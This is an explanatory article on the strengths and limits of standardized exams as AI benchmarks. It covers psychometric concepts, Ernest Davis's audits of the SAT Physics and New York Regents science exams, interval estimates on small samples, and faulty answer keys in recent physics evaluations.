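# Using standardized tests as AI benchmarks: what each test measures and how to examine one before adopting it

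## What a standardized test is and why AI researchers borrowed it

A standardized test is an exam that is given and scored in the same way for every candidate, so that scores are comparable. Examples include school science exams, university entrance exams, licensing exams for lawyers and doctors, and intelligence tests. In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems or track their progress. Researchers have often used exams written for people as benchmarks because the questions and correct answers already exist, along with records of how thousands of people scored. But the makers of these exams had human candidates in mind throughout, and what a machine's score can show depends a good deal on how the exam was designed.

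A single question on a test is called an item. In ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms*, an item includes the question, any material printed with it, and the answer choices or scoring rules. (ETS writes the SAT, an American college entrance exam.) The answer key lists the answers that the test's makers count as correct. A construct is the ability or knowledge that the makers want to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematics achievement or general cognitive ability.

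Showing that a score measures its construct takes evidence, and the testing profession sets out rules for that evidence in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish together. The first chapter of the 2014 edition, *Validity*, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Validity therefore applies to a particular use of a score, not to the test itself, and the chapter treats the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake. For example, evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course does not justify using it to judge their teachers. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a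 measure of the intended construct.

A score can fail to capture all of its construct. A reading test with too narrow a range of passages, for example, leaves out part of what reading is, a fault the *Standards* call construct underrepresentation. A score can also reflect something outside the construct, as when a mathematics test's questions are so wordy that pupils still learning English lose marks because of their English.

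### Ranking and certifying

Some exams rank their candidates, which helps a university with more applicants than places compare them. A candidate's rank can be reported as a percentile, which is roughly the percentage of people in a norm group who scored no higher. The norm group is the set of people whose results are used to convert a raw score into a percentile, an IQ or an age equivalent. The same sixty correct answers might put a candidate near the top of a norm group of fourteen-year-olds but in the middle of a norm group of undergraduates. ETS notes that percentiles are comparable only if they refer to the same people taking the same test.

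Other exams certify a minimum standard. Mark Raymond, writing on the content of credentialing exams, describes their purpose as verifying that candidates have mastered the knowledge, skills and abilities deemed necessary for work in a profession. The makers set a cut score and every candidate who reaches it passes, so in principle everybody could pass. Someone can still convert a licensing exam's scores into percentiles, but its makers designed it around the cut score and had no need to separate very good candidates from excellent ones.

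Scoring at the 90th percentile means that a system did better than about 90% of a particular group of people, whereas passing means that it reached a threshold that experts chose for people with a certain kind of preparation.

### How test makers choose items

Experts usually write and review new test items, then try them out repeatedly on hundreds or thousands of people before using them in a real test (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025, *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*). The trials give two figures for each item, difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is how hard the item is for a given population, and its simplest measure is the share of people who get it right. Discrimination is how well the item separates stronger from weaker candidates, commonly measured by the correlation between people's scores on the item and their scores on the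 whole test.

An item can have a sensible difficulty and still be useless. Suppose 60% of candidates answer each of two items correctly. On the first, 90% of the stronger half and 30% of the weaker half are correct. On the second, 60% of each half are correct. Test makers may well remove the second item because it doesn't distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones. It may be ambiguous, have a wrong answer in the key, or depend on something unrelated to the rest of the test.

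The Rasch model, a standard formula in test theory, shows why difficulty matters as much as it does. It gives the chance P that a candidate answers an item correctly:

P = e^(θ−b) / (1 + e^(θ−b))

Here θ is the candidate's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on one scale. When the two are equal, P is one half. The candidate has a 73% chance of answering correctly when θ is one unit above b, and an 88% chance when it is two units above. The model assumes that difficulty is the only property of an item that affects P. Säuberli and colleagues use a fuller version, P = c + (1−c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b))), in which a is the item's discrimination and c is the chance that someone for whom the item is far too hard guesses correctly. Setting a to 1 and c to 0 gives the Rasch formula.

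How much does one answer reveal about a candidate's ability? Statisticians measure this by the information the item carries, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the square of the slope of P (how fast the chance of success changes with ability) divided by the variance of the outcome. In the Rasch model the slope is P(1−P), and so is the variance. The information is therefore simply

I = P(1−P)

An item that a candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information, the maximum for any item. An item with a 99% chance provides 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of the total. Twenty-five items at 50% therefore give a total of 6.25 and a standard error of 0.4. The table shows how many easier items are needed to reach the same standard error.

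| Ability minus difficulty (θ−b) | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Items needed to match 25 items at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | about 32 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | about 60 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | about 138 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.01 | about 631 |

If everybody gets an item right, P is 1 and the information is 1 × 0 = 0. The item adds the same point to every score, so it doesn't change the order of the candidates. Test makers drop such items because testing time is limited. Adaptive tests go further by having a computer pick each question based on earlier answers, so that candidates avoid questions that are much too easy or much too hard for them.

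Certification exams differ slightly. Their makers want scores to be most precise near the cut score, and they may keep a few easy items because the profession insists on the content. But an item that every candidate answers correctly cannot help separate those who should pass from those who should fail.

The P in all this arithmetic comes from the people in the trials. An item that carries nothing for ten-year-olds could carry the full 0.25 for some other population, if half of that population would get it wrong. (Whether the answers of machines follow the same curves at all is a question of measurement invariance, which matters most for intelligence tests.)

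### Why researchers turned to exams

For decades the best-known measure of machine intelligence was the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A human judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. By the early 2000s many researchers were unhappy with the test. Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, praised its clarity but objected that human intelligence has many dimensions and that the judge has to combine them all into one judgment. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, reported other critics' complaints that the test focuses too much on behaviour and language and has no grounding in the physical world.

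Exams looked like a remedy for the Turing test's problems. They cover separate subjects and give a number instead of a verdict, and a machine can make visible progress on one long before it could fool a judge. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Bringsjord and Schimanski, 2003) proposed defining the whole field through tests. Bringsjord and Schimanski thought the Turing test was so ambitious that nobody had made real progress towards it; at a conference in 2000 to mark Turing's prediction, no program conversed better than a toddler. They suggested "Psychometric AI", the effort to build systems that perform solidly on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. Because the tests had a scientific pedigree, they were fairly confident that a machine that could pass them would, as a side effect, be capable of many other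 high-level feats.

Their own robot, PERI, is a reason to doubt that inference. It could do the Block Design part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, in which the candidate arranges coloured blocks to match a pattern. It worked out the solution to any arrangement in under a second and then assembled the blocks with a mechanical gripper. Bringsjord and Schimanski acknowledged that they had not designed PERI to think as a person does; it ran a general algorithm for block puzzles. People who do well at Block Design have no such algorithm ready, and the link between the puzzle and wider ability comes from people's results. The *Standards* give a similar warning about tests of mathematical reasoning, where someone has to check that the candidates are reasoning and not following a routine that works only for the items on the test.

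MITRE proposed a more practical plan two years later in *Selected Grand Challenges in Cognitive Science* (2005), a report to DARPA, the US military's research agency. Later papers cite it as Brachman and colleagues, after one of its contributors, although MITRE's record credits Bayer, Damianos and colleagues. One of the report's four challenges was for a machine to take the SAT and reach the 50th percentile of the high school students taking it that year. The machine would run on a laptop with no internet connection and have the same three hours and forty-five minutes as the students. The suggested prize was one million dollars. Bringsjord also contributed to this challenge.

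MITRE judged the SAT a strong candidate because the measurement was simple, the tests were already in production and the public would care about the result. It also acknowledged weaknesses. The multiple-choice writing questions deal only with refinements, because the SAT's makers assume that college-bound students can already write ordinary sentences. Only the essay required the machine to write at length, and MITRE expected that to stay out of reach for about twenty years, though language models managed it well before then. More seriously, MITRE conceded that whether SAT scores predict success at university was controversial even for people, and that there were no data for computers. DARPA would be gambling that the technology needed for the test was useful for anything else.

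The idea spread anyway. By 2018 Sachan, Seo and colleagues were teaching a conference tutorial, *Standardized Tests as benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence*, on exams as replacements for the Turing test. Exams were also attractive because outsiders had written the questions, whereas AI researchers had made most of the field's benchmarks themselves. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) mentions this in defence of its own choice.

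### What the exams leave out

The most direct challenge to all this came from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014). Davis starts from the fact that exam writers concentrate on what students find difficult. They leave out whatever "any fool knows", since there is no point in asking a question that every candidate will get right. No exam needs to check whether students know that folding a watermelon will not make it fit into a sandwich bag, that people with their eyes shut cannot see, or that opening a window on a cold day makes a warm room colder. Examiners can assume that every student knows such things, but they cannot assume it of a machine, which may have learned its physics in an entirely different way.

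Davis does not use the Rasch formula, but it leads to the same conclusion, that the items a test maker discards because they provide no information about students might provide a great deal about a machine. The only exception he allows is tests of cognitive impairment, which is consistent with this reasoning because the examiner cannot assume that everyone will get the easy questions right.

The exam still works as a measure of students, because people who know formal chemistry also know that liquid pours from a test tube into a beaker and spills if the tube is upside down over the table. A good chemistry mark can therefore stand for both kinds of knowledge. With a machine, a researcher can only assume that the two go together, and if that assumption is wrong, the exam underrepresents the construct the researcher has in mind.

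As far as Davis could tell from the exams he examined, a program could pass with very little obvious knowledge. He rejects the argument that harder questions test this knowledge indirectly because candidates need it as background. On a sample physics paper, he counted few questions that drew on everyday knowledge in any depth. This is one reader's judgment about a small number of exams, and it may not hold for others.

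His broader premise, that different things are hard for people and machines, has some later support. Säuberli and colleagues gave 18 openly available language models exam questions whose difficulty for people was known, and checked whether the models were more confident in the right answer when people found the question easier. The correlations were strongest, from 0.32 to 0.56, on reading questions for intermediate learners of English. They were mostly weaker on other questions, and on some history questions for fourth-graders, several models were more confident in the right answer when people found the question harder.

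Davis's argument does not depend on machines lacking common sense, though some of what he wrote leans toward predicting that they will. A present-day system may know all about watermelons and sandwich bags, but its mark on a physics exam would be no evidence of that, because none of the questions required that knowledge. Finding out would take a test that asks about such things directly.

Davis also considers the practical advantages of exams and finds most of them small. Exams save researchers the work of writing questions, but researchers in computational linguistics had learned that serious evaluation requires that work regardless. Researchers who write their own tests may favour their own methods, but he expects this to distort results less than borrowing a test made for people. He sees little use in good records of human performance, because a program may be superhuman at one moment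 and hopelessly confused the next, and so matches no human age or level of schooling. The one serious advantage he grants is that the public understands an exam result at once, though people also readily conclude that a program which passes a test has the intelligence of a person who passes it. If the owner of an exam will release it only under a non-disclosure agreement, he thinks researchers should refuse, because they could never discuss the program's answers to particular questions.

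Davis points out that many features of exams come from pressures unrelated to research. Millions of students sit them, so marking has to be cheap. The difficulty has to stay level from year to year, the content has to follow the curriculum, and hostile critics go over every question. Benchmark makers face none of these constraints and, in his view, have no reason to adopt them.

Davis considers exams a reasonable starting point, once the faulty questions are removed, for a collection that also includes the missing kinds of question. Besides the gap that nearly all exams share, each has gaps of its own because it was not written as an AI benchmark, so he asks researchers to check which of their aims an exam meets before they borrow it. The *Standards* similarly require anyone who proposes a use of the scores that the developer has not supported to supply the evidence for it. Davis checked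 two exams in this way, a fourth-grade science test from New York State and the SAT subject test in physics.

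## The SAT Physics test: coding every question against a research aim

The SAT Subject Test in Physics was a one-hour American exam with 75 five-option multiple-choice questions. Students took it to support their university applications, and some universities also used the scores to place them in courses. The College Board, the non-profit organisation that runs the SAT, wrote in its *Teacher's Guide to SAT Subject Tests in Science* (2012) that the exam measured what a student should know after a one-year high school physics course. Davis instead wanted to measure physical reasoning that connects formal science to the ordinary world, and he went through a whole exam paper question by question to see how much of it called on that ability.

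Davis used the first sample test in Kaplan's 2013–2014 preparation book because, he wrote, the actual tests were not available. He presumed that Kaplan, a company that coaches students for exams, knew what the real exam was like. He may have had a better option, because the College Board told teachers in 2012 that its own study guides, sold in bookshops, contained complete past tests.

### What the coding found

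Davis coded the questions on five dimensions: type of problem, kind of calculation, area of physics, use of geometry, and use of real-world knowledge. By type, 34 of the 75 were prediction questions, in which the candidate works out what will happen in a given situation. Another 10 required candidates to calculate or compare quantities, and 7 were about graphs. The smaller groups included identifying the relevant physical law (5), diagnosis (5) and planning (2).

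Davis found that 28 questions needed no calculation and only 13 needed arithmetic. In 8 more, the candidate only had to work out which quantity was larger or which way a quantity would change. Geometry came into 28 questions, but he found no useful way to categorize them.

He wrote that in some respects the exam met the aims of an AI benchmark "strikingly well". He praised its range of problem types and thought it reasonable that prediction had the largest share. He also liked that the exam depended little on exact arithmetic and heavily on qualitative reasoning. Computers have always been good at arithmetic, so an exam full of it would have been a poor test of physical understanding.

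He found two gaps. Only 8 questions used real-world knowledge, and only one required candidates to combine two areas of physics.

### The eight real-world questions

The count of eight depends on a rule that Davis admitted was strict. He did not count a question merely because it mentioned a real object. One question is about a car, for example, but "a mass" would have worked just as well. He also excluded questions about standard physics-problem equipment, such as pulleys, blocks, strings, resistors and batteries, when it behaves in the usual way. A question that required considering the pulley's mass or the string's thickness would have counted, but the test had none.

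Even the eight questions that passed the rule were mostly weak tests. In one, gas escapes from a newly opened soft drink bottle, and the candidate must pick the principle that explains how the gas's degree of disorder changes. The answer is the second law of thermodynamics, which a candidate can find from the word "disorder" alone. Davis judged three more questions to be at about this level. Two others depended on knowing what it means for a direction to point out of the page, which he expected programmers to handle with a special rule. Another required some knowledge of the inside of an electroscope, an instrument for detecting electric charge.

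He thought the remaining question came closest to what a benchmark needs. A passenger sits facing forward in an aeroplane with the window shades closed and the wings parallel to the ground. She hangs a ring from a chain, and the chain points straight down at the floor. The candidate has to decide whether the plane could be at rest, moving at a constant velocity, speeding up or slowing down.

When the plane speeds up, the chain has to slant to pull the ring forward with it. The tangent of the chain's angle from the vertical is the plane's acceleration divided by the acceleration due to gravity, so at 2 metres per second squared the chain would tilt by about 12 degrees. If the plane slowed down, the chain would tilt the other way. If the chain hangs vertically, the plane is not accelerating, so it is either at rest or moving at a constant velocity.

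The formal physics in this question is short, but the candidate also has to know that an aeroplane's floor is parallel to its wings, that gravity pulls at right angles to the ground, and what it looks like to hold one end of a chain with a ring on the other. Davis thought none of the other 74 questions required nearly such rich knowledge of the world. Even here, a program could ignore the wings and the floor and treat the ring as a pendulum in a box, because the chain is described as hanging vertically.

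### The question with no correct answer

The one question that combined two areas of physics was faulty. Two masses, M₁ and M₂, with charges Q₁ and Q₂, stay a distance r apart in space indefinitely, with no other forces acting on them. The candidate must choose which statement has to be true: both charges are positive, the first is positive and the second negative, the first is negative and the second positive, the charges are equal, or the masses are equal.

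Gravity pulls the masses together, so the electric force has to push them apart equally hard:

kQ₁Q₂/r² = GM₁M₂/r²

Here k and G are the constants for the electric force and for gravity. The distance cancels, which leaves Q₁Q₂ = GM₁M₂/k. The right-hand side is positive, so the two charges must have the same sign. The intended answer is that both are positive, but as Davis points out, both could equally well be negative. Nothing requires equal charges or equal masses either, so none of the five options has to be true. (If the masses are free to orbit each other, even opposite charges are possible.)

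A student can still get the mark, because the neighbouring questions are about the same two forces and make the examiner's intention fairly clear. A program could do the same by picking the least bad option. The mark then reflects skill at guessing what an examiner meant, which is outside the construct. For Davis's purposes, the test had no sound question that combined two areas.

One wrong answer in the key to a 75-question test is worth 1.3 percentage points. That hardly matters for a program that scores 60%, but it could be the only mark lost by a program that makes almost no mistakes.

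### Why examiners avoid real-world settings

Davis suggests two good reasons for an examiner to avoid questions like the one about the ring. The first is fairness, since a student who has flown may find the question easier than one who hasn't. The second is that everyday situations are complicated, which makes it harder to be sure that the physics behind the official answer is right. The College Board also had a reason to keep descriptions short, because it recommended the science tests to students who were still learning English, saying that these tests depended less on knowing the language.

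The fairness problem largely disappears when AI models take the test, and a researcher may want the extra language. The risk of getting the physics wrong remains and probably grows as the questions become more realistic, so writers of everyday physics benchmarks need to check the answer key at least as carefully as an examiner would.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Coverage is the share of a test's questions that require the ability a researcher wants to measure. For Davis's aim, coverage is 8 out of 75, or about 11%. A system that gets all eight real-world questions wrong and everything else right scores 67 out of 75, or about 89%.

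On the real exam, the College Board took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, so a blind guess among five options gained nothing on average. Under that rule, the same system would have 67 − 2 = 65 points. The College Board then converted points to a scale from 200 to 800. Students could get 800 without answering every question correctly, so the reported score might have hidden part or all of the gap.

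Even a high total is weak evidence of how well a system handles the eight real-world questions. A system that answers 70 of the 75 questions correctly (93%) could have gotten anywhere from 3 to 8 of these right, depending on how many of its five mistakes were on them.

The obvious remedy is to report the eight questions separately, but eight is a very small sample. Suppose that a system gets six of them right. The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range from 45% to 105%, which is impossible at the upper end. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied this problem with simulated test results for which they knew the true success rate. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, which holds for large samples, and on small ones it produced intervals that were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained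 the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a success rate p on n questions is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For six out of eight it runs from about 41% to 93%. Their Bayesian method gives nearly the same answer, 40% to 93%. Such a result shows that the system did better than guessing, which would average 20%, but it can't distinguish a system that fails more than half of such questions from one that rarely fails. Eight out of eight still leaves a range from 68% to 100%, whereas the usual formula would give an interval of no width at all.

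These ranges are probably also too narrow. The Wilson formula treats the questions as independent, but two of the eight are nearly identical questions about directions relative to the page. A system that could answer one would very likely answer both.

More real-world questions would narrow the interval. If a system got 54 out of 72 right, the same 75%, the interval would run from 64% to 84%. Collecting 72 questions would take nine papers at eight per paper.

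### How far to trust the audit

Davis was the only coder, he coded one practice test, and he devised the categories himself. His paper gives totals and a few examples and offers the details on request, so a reader cannot check how he coded most of the questions from the paper alone. He also wrote that he had no expertise in educational testing.

The choice of paper seems to have done little harm to the coverage of topics. The table compares the College Board's plan for the real exam with Davis's counts by area of physics, grouped to match the plan.

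| Topic | Share planned by the College Board | Kaplan paper, from Davis's counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 36–42% | 35% (26 questions) |
| Electricity and magnetism | 18–24% | 21% (16) |
| Waves and optics | 15–19% | 20% (15) |
| Heat and thermodynamics | 6–11% | 8% (6) |
| Modern physics | 6–11% | 12% (9) |
| Miscellaneous, including questions across topics | 4–9% | 4% (3) |

The topics closely match the plan, but the plan did not set a share for questions about everyday situations, so the match does not show whether eight such questions is typical. If the questions on other papers came from the same mixture, a Wilson interval for 8 out of 75 would put the share of such questions between about 5% and 20%.

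The categories matter more, because a researcher interested in multi-step reasoning would have judged the exam much more favorably than Davis did. The College Board planned for 20% to 33% of the exam, or 15 to 25 questions, to be "multiple-concept" problems, in which candidates combine two or more physical relationships. Davis found only one because he counted only questions that combine different areas of physics. In one of the College Board's sample questions, the candidate works out the specific heat of ethanol from the energy needed to melt it and then warm it. That takes two relationships, but both belong to the study of heat.

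Another coder might also have defined "real-world knowledge" differently. In one College Board sample question, a fire engine has its siren on, a car is approaching and two people are on the pavement. The candidate has to rank the pitches that these two and the two drivers hear. Under Davis's rule, this might count as just a moving source and four listeners. But the candidate also has to realise that the siren moves with the fire engine's driver, which another coder could reasonably count as real-world knowledge.

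A second coder would have been a useful check, though percent agreement can mislead when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each mark eight of the 75 questions as real-world, and five of these are the same. They agree on 69 questions, or 92%, but on only 5 of the 11 that at least one of them marked.

Davis's main conclusion holds even with a good deal of this kind of disagreement. The next table shows, for stricter and looser counts of the real-world questions, how a system would score if it failed all of them and got the rest right.

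| Which questions count as real-world | Number | Score of a system that fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ring in the aeroplane | 1 | 99% |
| Davis's eight without the four slightest | 4 | 95% |
| Davis's eight | 8 | 89% |
| Twice as many as Davis found | 16 | 79% |

Even if a coder counted twice as many questions as Davis did, a system could still do well on the test without the ability he cared about. His count is rough but good enough for this purpose. It would not support a finer comparison, such as a claim that one exam has 11% coverage and another 14%.

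### Secret papers

Davis objected to non-disclosure agreements even for the SAT itself, whose owners released unpublished papers to researchers only on those terms. He granted that an official paper carries more authority than a practice one, but thought the loss from non-disclosure far outweighed that gain. He applied the same rule to a well-known 1985 test of basic physics.

His own audit is a good argument for this. Because he could print the question about the charged masses, any reader can work through it and see that the answer key is wrong. Under a non-disclosure agreement, he could at most have reported that one answer seemed mistaken.

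Keeping a test secret has a benefit that Davis did not weigh. It is one of the few reliable defences against contamination, where published questions end up in a model's training data and the model may then recall an answer instead of working it out.

That defence can make scores hard for outsiders to check. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems whose official solutions they could not obtain. The testing company Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 problems, without giving results for each one. Ansari and colleagues had physicists derive their own answers to 56 of the problems. With the wording unchanged, the model scored 83%. They attribute most of the difference to how the answers were marked. Part of the gap may have other causes, because the two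 scores come from different sets of problems and separate evaluations, but outsiders cannot determine how much without the official key and the individual results.

The choice between secret and published papers is now mostly historical for the SAT physics exam. The College Board announced on 19 January 2021 that it was ending the Subject Tests (Associated Press, 2021). They stopped at once in the United States, while students abroad had two last sittings in May and June of that year, according to VOA's *SAT Cancels Tests in US and Abroad*. The College Board explained in *What were SAT Subject Tests?* that it wanted to reduce the demands on students. There will be no new papers and no new candidates to compare a machine with, and the old papers have had years to enter training data.

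### Where models stand now

Current models do extremely well on harder physics exams than this one. In late 2025, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues gave models 18 university exam questions on mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics (*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, 2026). Each model answered every question three times, and people marked the answers against a marking scheme. ChatGPT-5.1 averaged between 98% and 100% in each subject, and Gemini 3.0 Pro between 97% and 99%.

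AI models used to do worse on physics problems with diagrams. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (Bralin and Rebello, 2026) tested o4-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, on 1,203 problems from a standard textbook. The model got 96% of the text-only problems right but 79% of those with images.

Donaldson and colleagues' original set of 30 questions included six with figures, but models could reliably solve five of those from the text alone. Only one, about an electric circuit, required its figure, and the earlier models scored between 12% and 15% on it. Because the original set barely tested whether models could read a diagram, the researchers wrote 15 new questions, five per subject, that nobody could solve without the diagram. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96% in quantum mechanics, and ChatGPT-5.1 scored between 94% and 96%. The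 sample is small, but every question in it tests diagram reading.

When models are this good, much of their apparent failure comes from faults in the test. Besides CritPt, Ansari and colleagues examined five other physics benchmarks, three of which took their questions from existing exercises and exams or were of similar difficulty. In those three, physicists reviewed 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt and found only four real mistakes by the model. The other 148 apparent failures came from faulty questions, wrong keys or bad marking. For example, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is a weight, and the automatic marker gave it no credit because the key had the equivalent expression √6P/18. After the physicists removed faulty questions and corrected the marking, the model's average on the three sets was between 90% and 95%. The sets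 before and after differ, so the size of the rise is only approximate.

Some questions that experts wrote specifically for machines also have wrong answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for AI systems, and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

A researcher would now learn very little about a leading AI model from an SAT Physics test. If the AI has a 99% chance of getting each question right, all 75 questions together carry about as much information under the Rasch model as three questions that it has an even chance of answering correctly. Even a perfect score would include only eight correct answers to real-world questions, which is too few to show that the AI can reliably connect physics to ordinary life.

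## The New York Regents science exams: whether everyday knowledge is tested, and what an A meant

New York State sets science exams for pupils in fourth, eighth and twelfth grade, at the end of primary, middle and high school. AI researchers call all of them Regents exams, after the board that oversees the state's education system. Only 8 of the 75 questions on the SAT physics paper drew on everyday knowledge, but Davis found that practically every question did on the fourth-grade science exam, taken at age nine or ten. He still thought the fourth-grade exam was a poor benchmark for physics, and two researchers who were building a program to pass that exam disagreed with much of his argument.

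In *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (2016), Peter Clark and Oren Etzioni accepted that no exam would ask whether you can get a watermelon into a bag by folding it, but argued that many exam questions require such everyday knowledge indirectly. In one of their examples, a student reaches into a bag of smooth objects without looking and has to say which property she can most likely identify: shape, color, ability to reflect light or ability to conduct electricity. To answer, a candidate has to know that touch detects shape and that someone who isn't looking can't detect color. Clark and Etzioni were not neutral judges of the exam, since both worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Clark managed Aristo, a project to build a program that answers school science questions.

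Clark and Etzioni also argued that researchers who write their own common-sense questions tend to test their own idea of common sense, whereas exams offer a natural variety of questions that nobody chose with AI in mind. Davis had already considered and rejected their central claim.

A question is good evidence of everyday knowledge only if a system without that knowledge would probably get it wrong. A child may answer the bag question by imagining a hand in a bag, but a program may answer it because "feel" and "shape" often occur in the same sentences. Clark and Etzioni usually describe the knowledge needed to answer a question *reliably*, while a benchmark records only whether the answer was right.

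### Four disputed questions

Both sides liked the question in which a student puts two identical plants in the same soil and gives them equal amounts of water. One plant stands near a sunny window and the other in a dark room. The candidate has to choose whether the experiment tests the plants' response to light, air, water or soil. Clark and Etzioni say that answering reliably requires some idea of an experiment, in which two cases differ in a single condition, and knowing that a sunny window gives light and a dark room doesn't. Davis agreed with this analysis and thought the question was very much the kind he was looking for.

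Even this question has a shortcut. Its wording rules out soil and water, and of the two remaining options, only light goes with "sunny" and "dark". According to Clark and Etzioni, search and word-correlation methods did poorly on it, so the programs of the time evidently could not use the shortcut. A better program might use it to answer correctly without any knowledge of what an experiment is.

The bicycle question comes from the 2011 exam. A student notices that a bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one, and the test-taker must choose whether this is because the smooth road has less gravity, more gravity, less friction or more friction. The expected answer is less friction. Clark and Etzioni thought a program would have to envision both roads and apply a simple model in which a smoother road has less friction and less friction means more speed.

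Davis objects that the physics is wrong. A bicycle wheel rolls without sliding, so the part of the tire touching the road is momentarily at rest. Once there is enough friction to prevent slipping, more should hardly matter. With very little friction, as on ice, nobody can ride. He thinks rough roads are slow because the bicycle moves up and down too much. One could defend the answer key if "friction" loosely includes rolling resistance, which is higher on rough surfaces. Davis adds that students and AI systems would lose marks for knowing too much physics, but that seems unlikely here, because "less friction" is still the least bad of the four options.

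The bigger problem for the dispute about everyday knowledge is that the question includes the everyday fact. Candidates can read in the first sentence that bicycles go faster on smooth roads, so they only need to know the textbook association between smoothness and low friction.

In the roller-skate question, fourth graders are planning a race, and the candidate must choose the best surface from gravel, sand, blacktop (asphalt) and grass. Here the candidate does have to supply everyday knowledge. Clark and Etzioni break the reasoning into steps: the race involves skating, people skate on a surface, a smooth surface is best, and blacktop is smooth. They also note that "sand" often occurs with "surface", "grass" with "race", and "gravel" with "graders" (also the name of machines that level roads), so guesses based on word statistics lead to wrong answers.

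Davis thinks the reasoning is incomplete, because the main trouble with sand is that skates sink into it and it can damage their bearings. He suspects that children simply remember skating, and that a program would do something similar by counting how often each surface is mentioned with roller-skate races on the web. Word statistics misled one program in 2016, but they could help another that has more text to draw on. Asking why sand is a bad choice would reveal more than the original question does.

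The last question is from the 2014 exam. A table gives the noon temperature in a New York city on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees Fahrenheit, and pupils have to use the pattern to predict the temperature on the fifth Wednesday. The New York State Education Department's *Grade 4 Elementary-Level Science Test Rating Guide for Part II* (2014) allows credit only for 54°F.

Davis found it appalling that an exam would teach children that what they learn at school has no connection with the world they know. The department's guide classifies the question under recognizing patterns. It is clear enough as an exercise in continuing a sequence, but absurd as a question about weather, since the same rule predicts 171°F for the last Wednesday in December. A program can answer it by continuing any arithmetic sequence that ends in a blank, and Davis points out that such a program is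 much easier to write than one that realizes the question is nonsense. Everyday knowledge doesn't help here and could even make a candidate lose the mark.

Clark and Etzioni are right about what a thoughtful child would draw on to answer the plants and roller-skate questions, but Davis is right that a correct answer is often weak evidence that the test-taker drew on it. The two sides picked these four items to make a point, so the items can't show how common each kind of question is.

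### The whole 2014 paper

Davis sorted the 45 written questions on the 2014 fourth-grade paper by subject, using broad definitions.

| Subject | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 23 | 51% |
| Physics | 13 | 29% |
| Earth science | 7 | 16% |
| Astronomy | 2 | 4% |

The state's own classification is close to this, with 21 questions on living things and 24 on the physical world.

Davis thought the exam had "some value" as a test of whether a machine understands basic biology, because its questions deal with fundamental matters and the gap in obvious knowledge is much smaller than in physics. Still, no question depends on knowing that a dead cow will never live again, or that a mammal is born where its mother is but not necessarily where its father is. He called the exam "entirely inadequate" as a test of basic physics. It had few physics questions, the quality control was poor, and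 the questions covered fairly unimportant facts, such as that black objects get hotter in the sun than white ones. A child also has to know, for instance, that peanuts stay in a jar if you shake it with the lid on, and Davis wrote a question about this for his own collection.

Anyone can compare these verdicts with the paper itself, which is also available in an official Spanish edition, the New York State Education Department's *4º Grado Nivel Primario Examen de Ciencias* (2014). Some of the questions are more elementary than Davis's general argument would suggest. Question 19 asks whether kittens lose weight, gain weight or stay the same as they grow into cats. It would fit easily among the questions that Davis wrote to illustrate what exams leave out, one of which asks whether a squirrel's parents are older than the squirrel. Question 9 is about physics: someone leaves a tray of ice cubes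 on a table, and the candidate has to say what they will be like the next day. (They will be liquid and warmer.)

So exams tend to omit what any fool knows, but those for nine-year-olds, at least, don't always do so. The two easiest questions on the paper do fit this tendency, because they are practice items that carry no marks. One is about what frozen water is called, and the other is about which of a bird, a frog, a mouse and a rabbit has wings.

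The paper also supports another of Davis's complaints, that the exam uses very similar problems from year to year. Its first question closely resembles the one about the two plants. A student plants two bean seeds in identical pots with the same type of soil, puts one pot in a closet and the other near a sunny window, and gives each 15 milliliters of water a day. The candidate has to say what differed. The new version no longer mentions darkness, so a candidate has to know that closets are dark or eliminate the other three options. Question 8 is a simpler version of the one about the bag. Davis warned that a program trained on some years' exams and tested on others would probably get an unrealistically high score.

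### Aristo from 2014 to 2019

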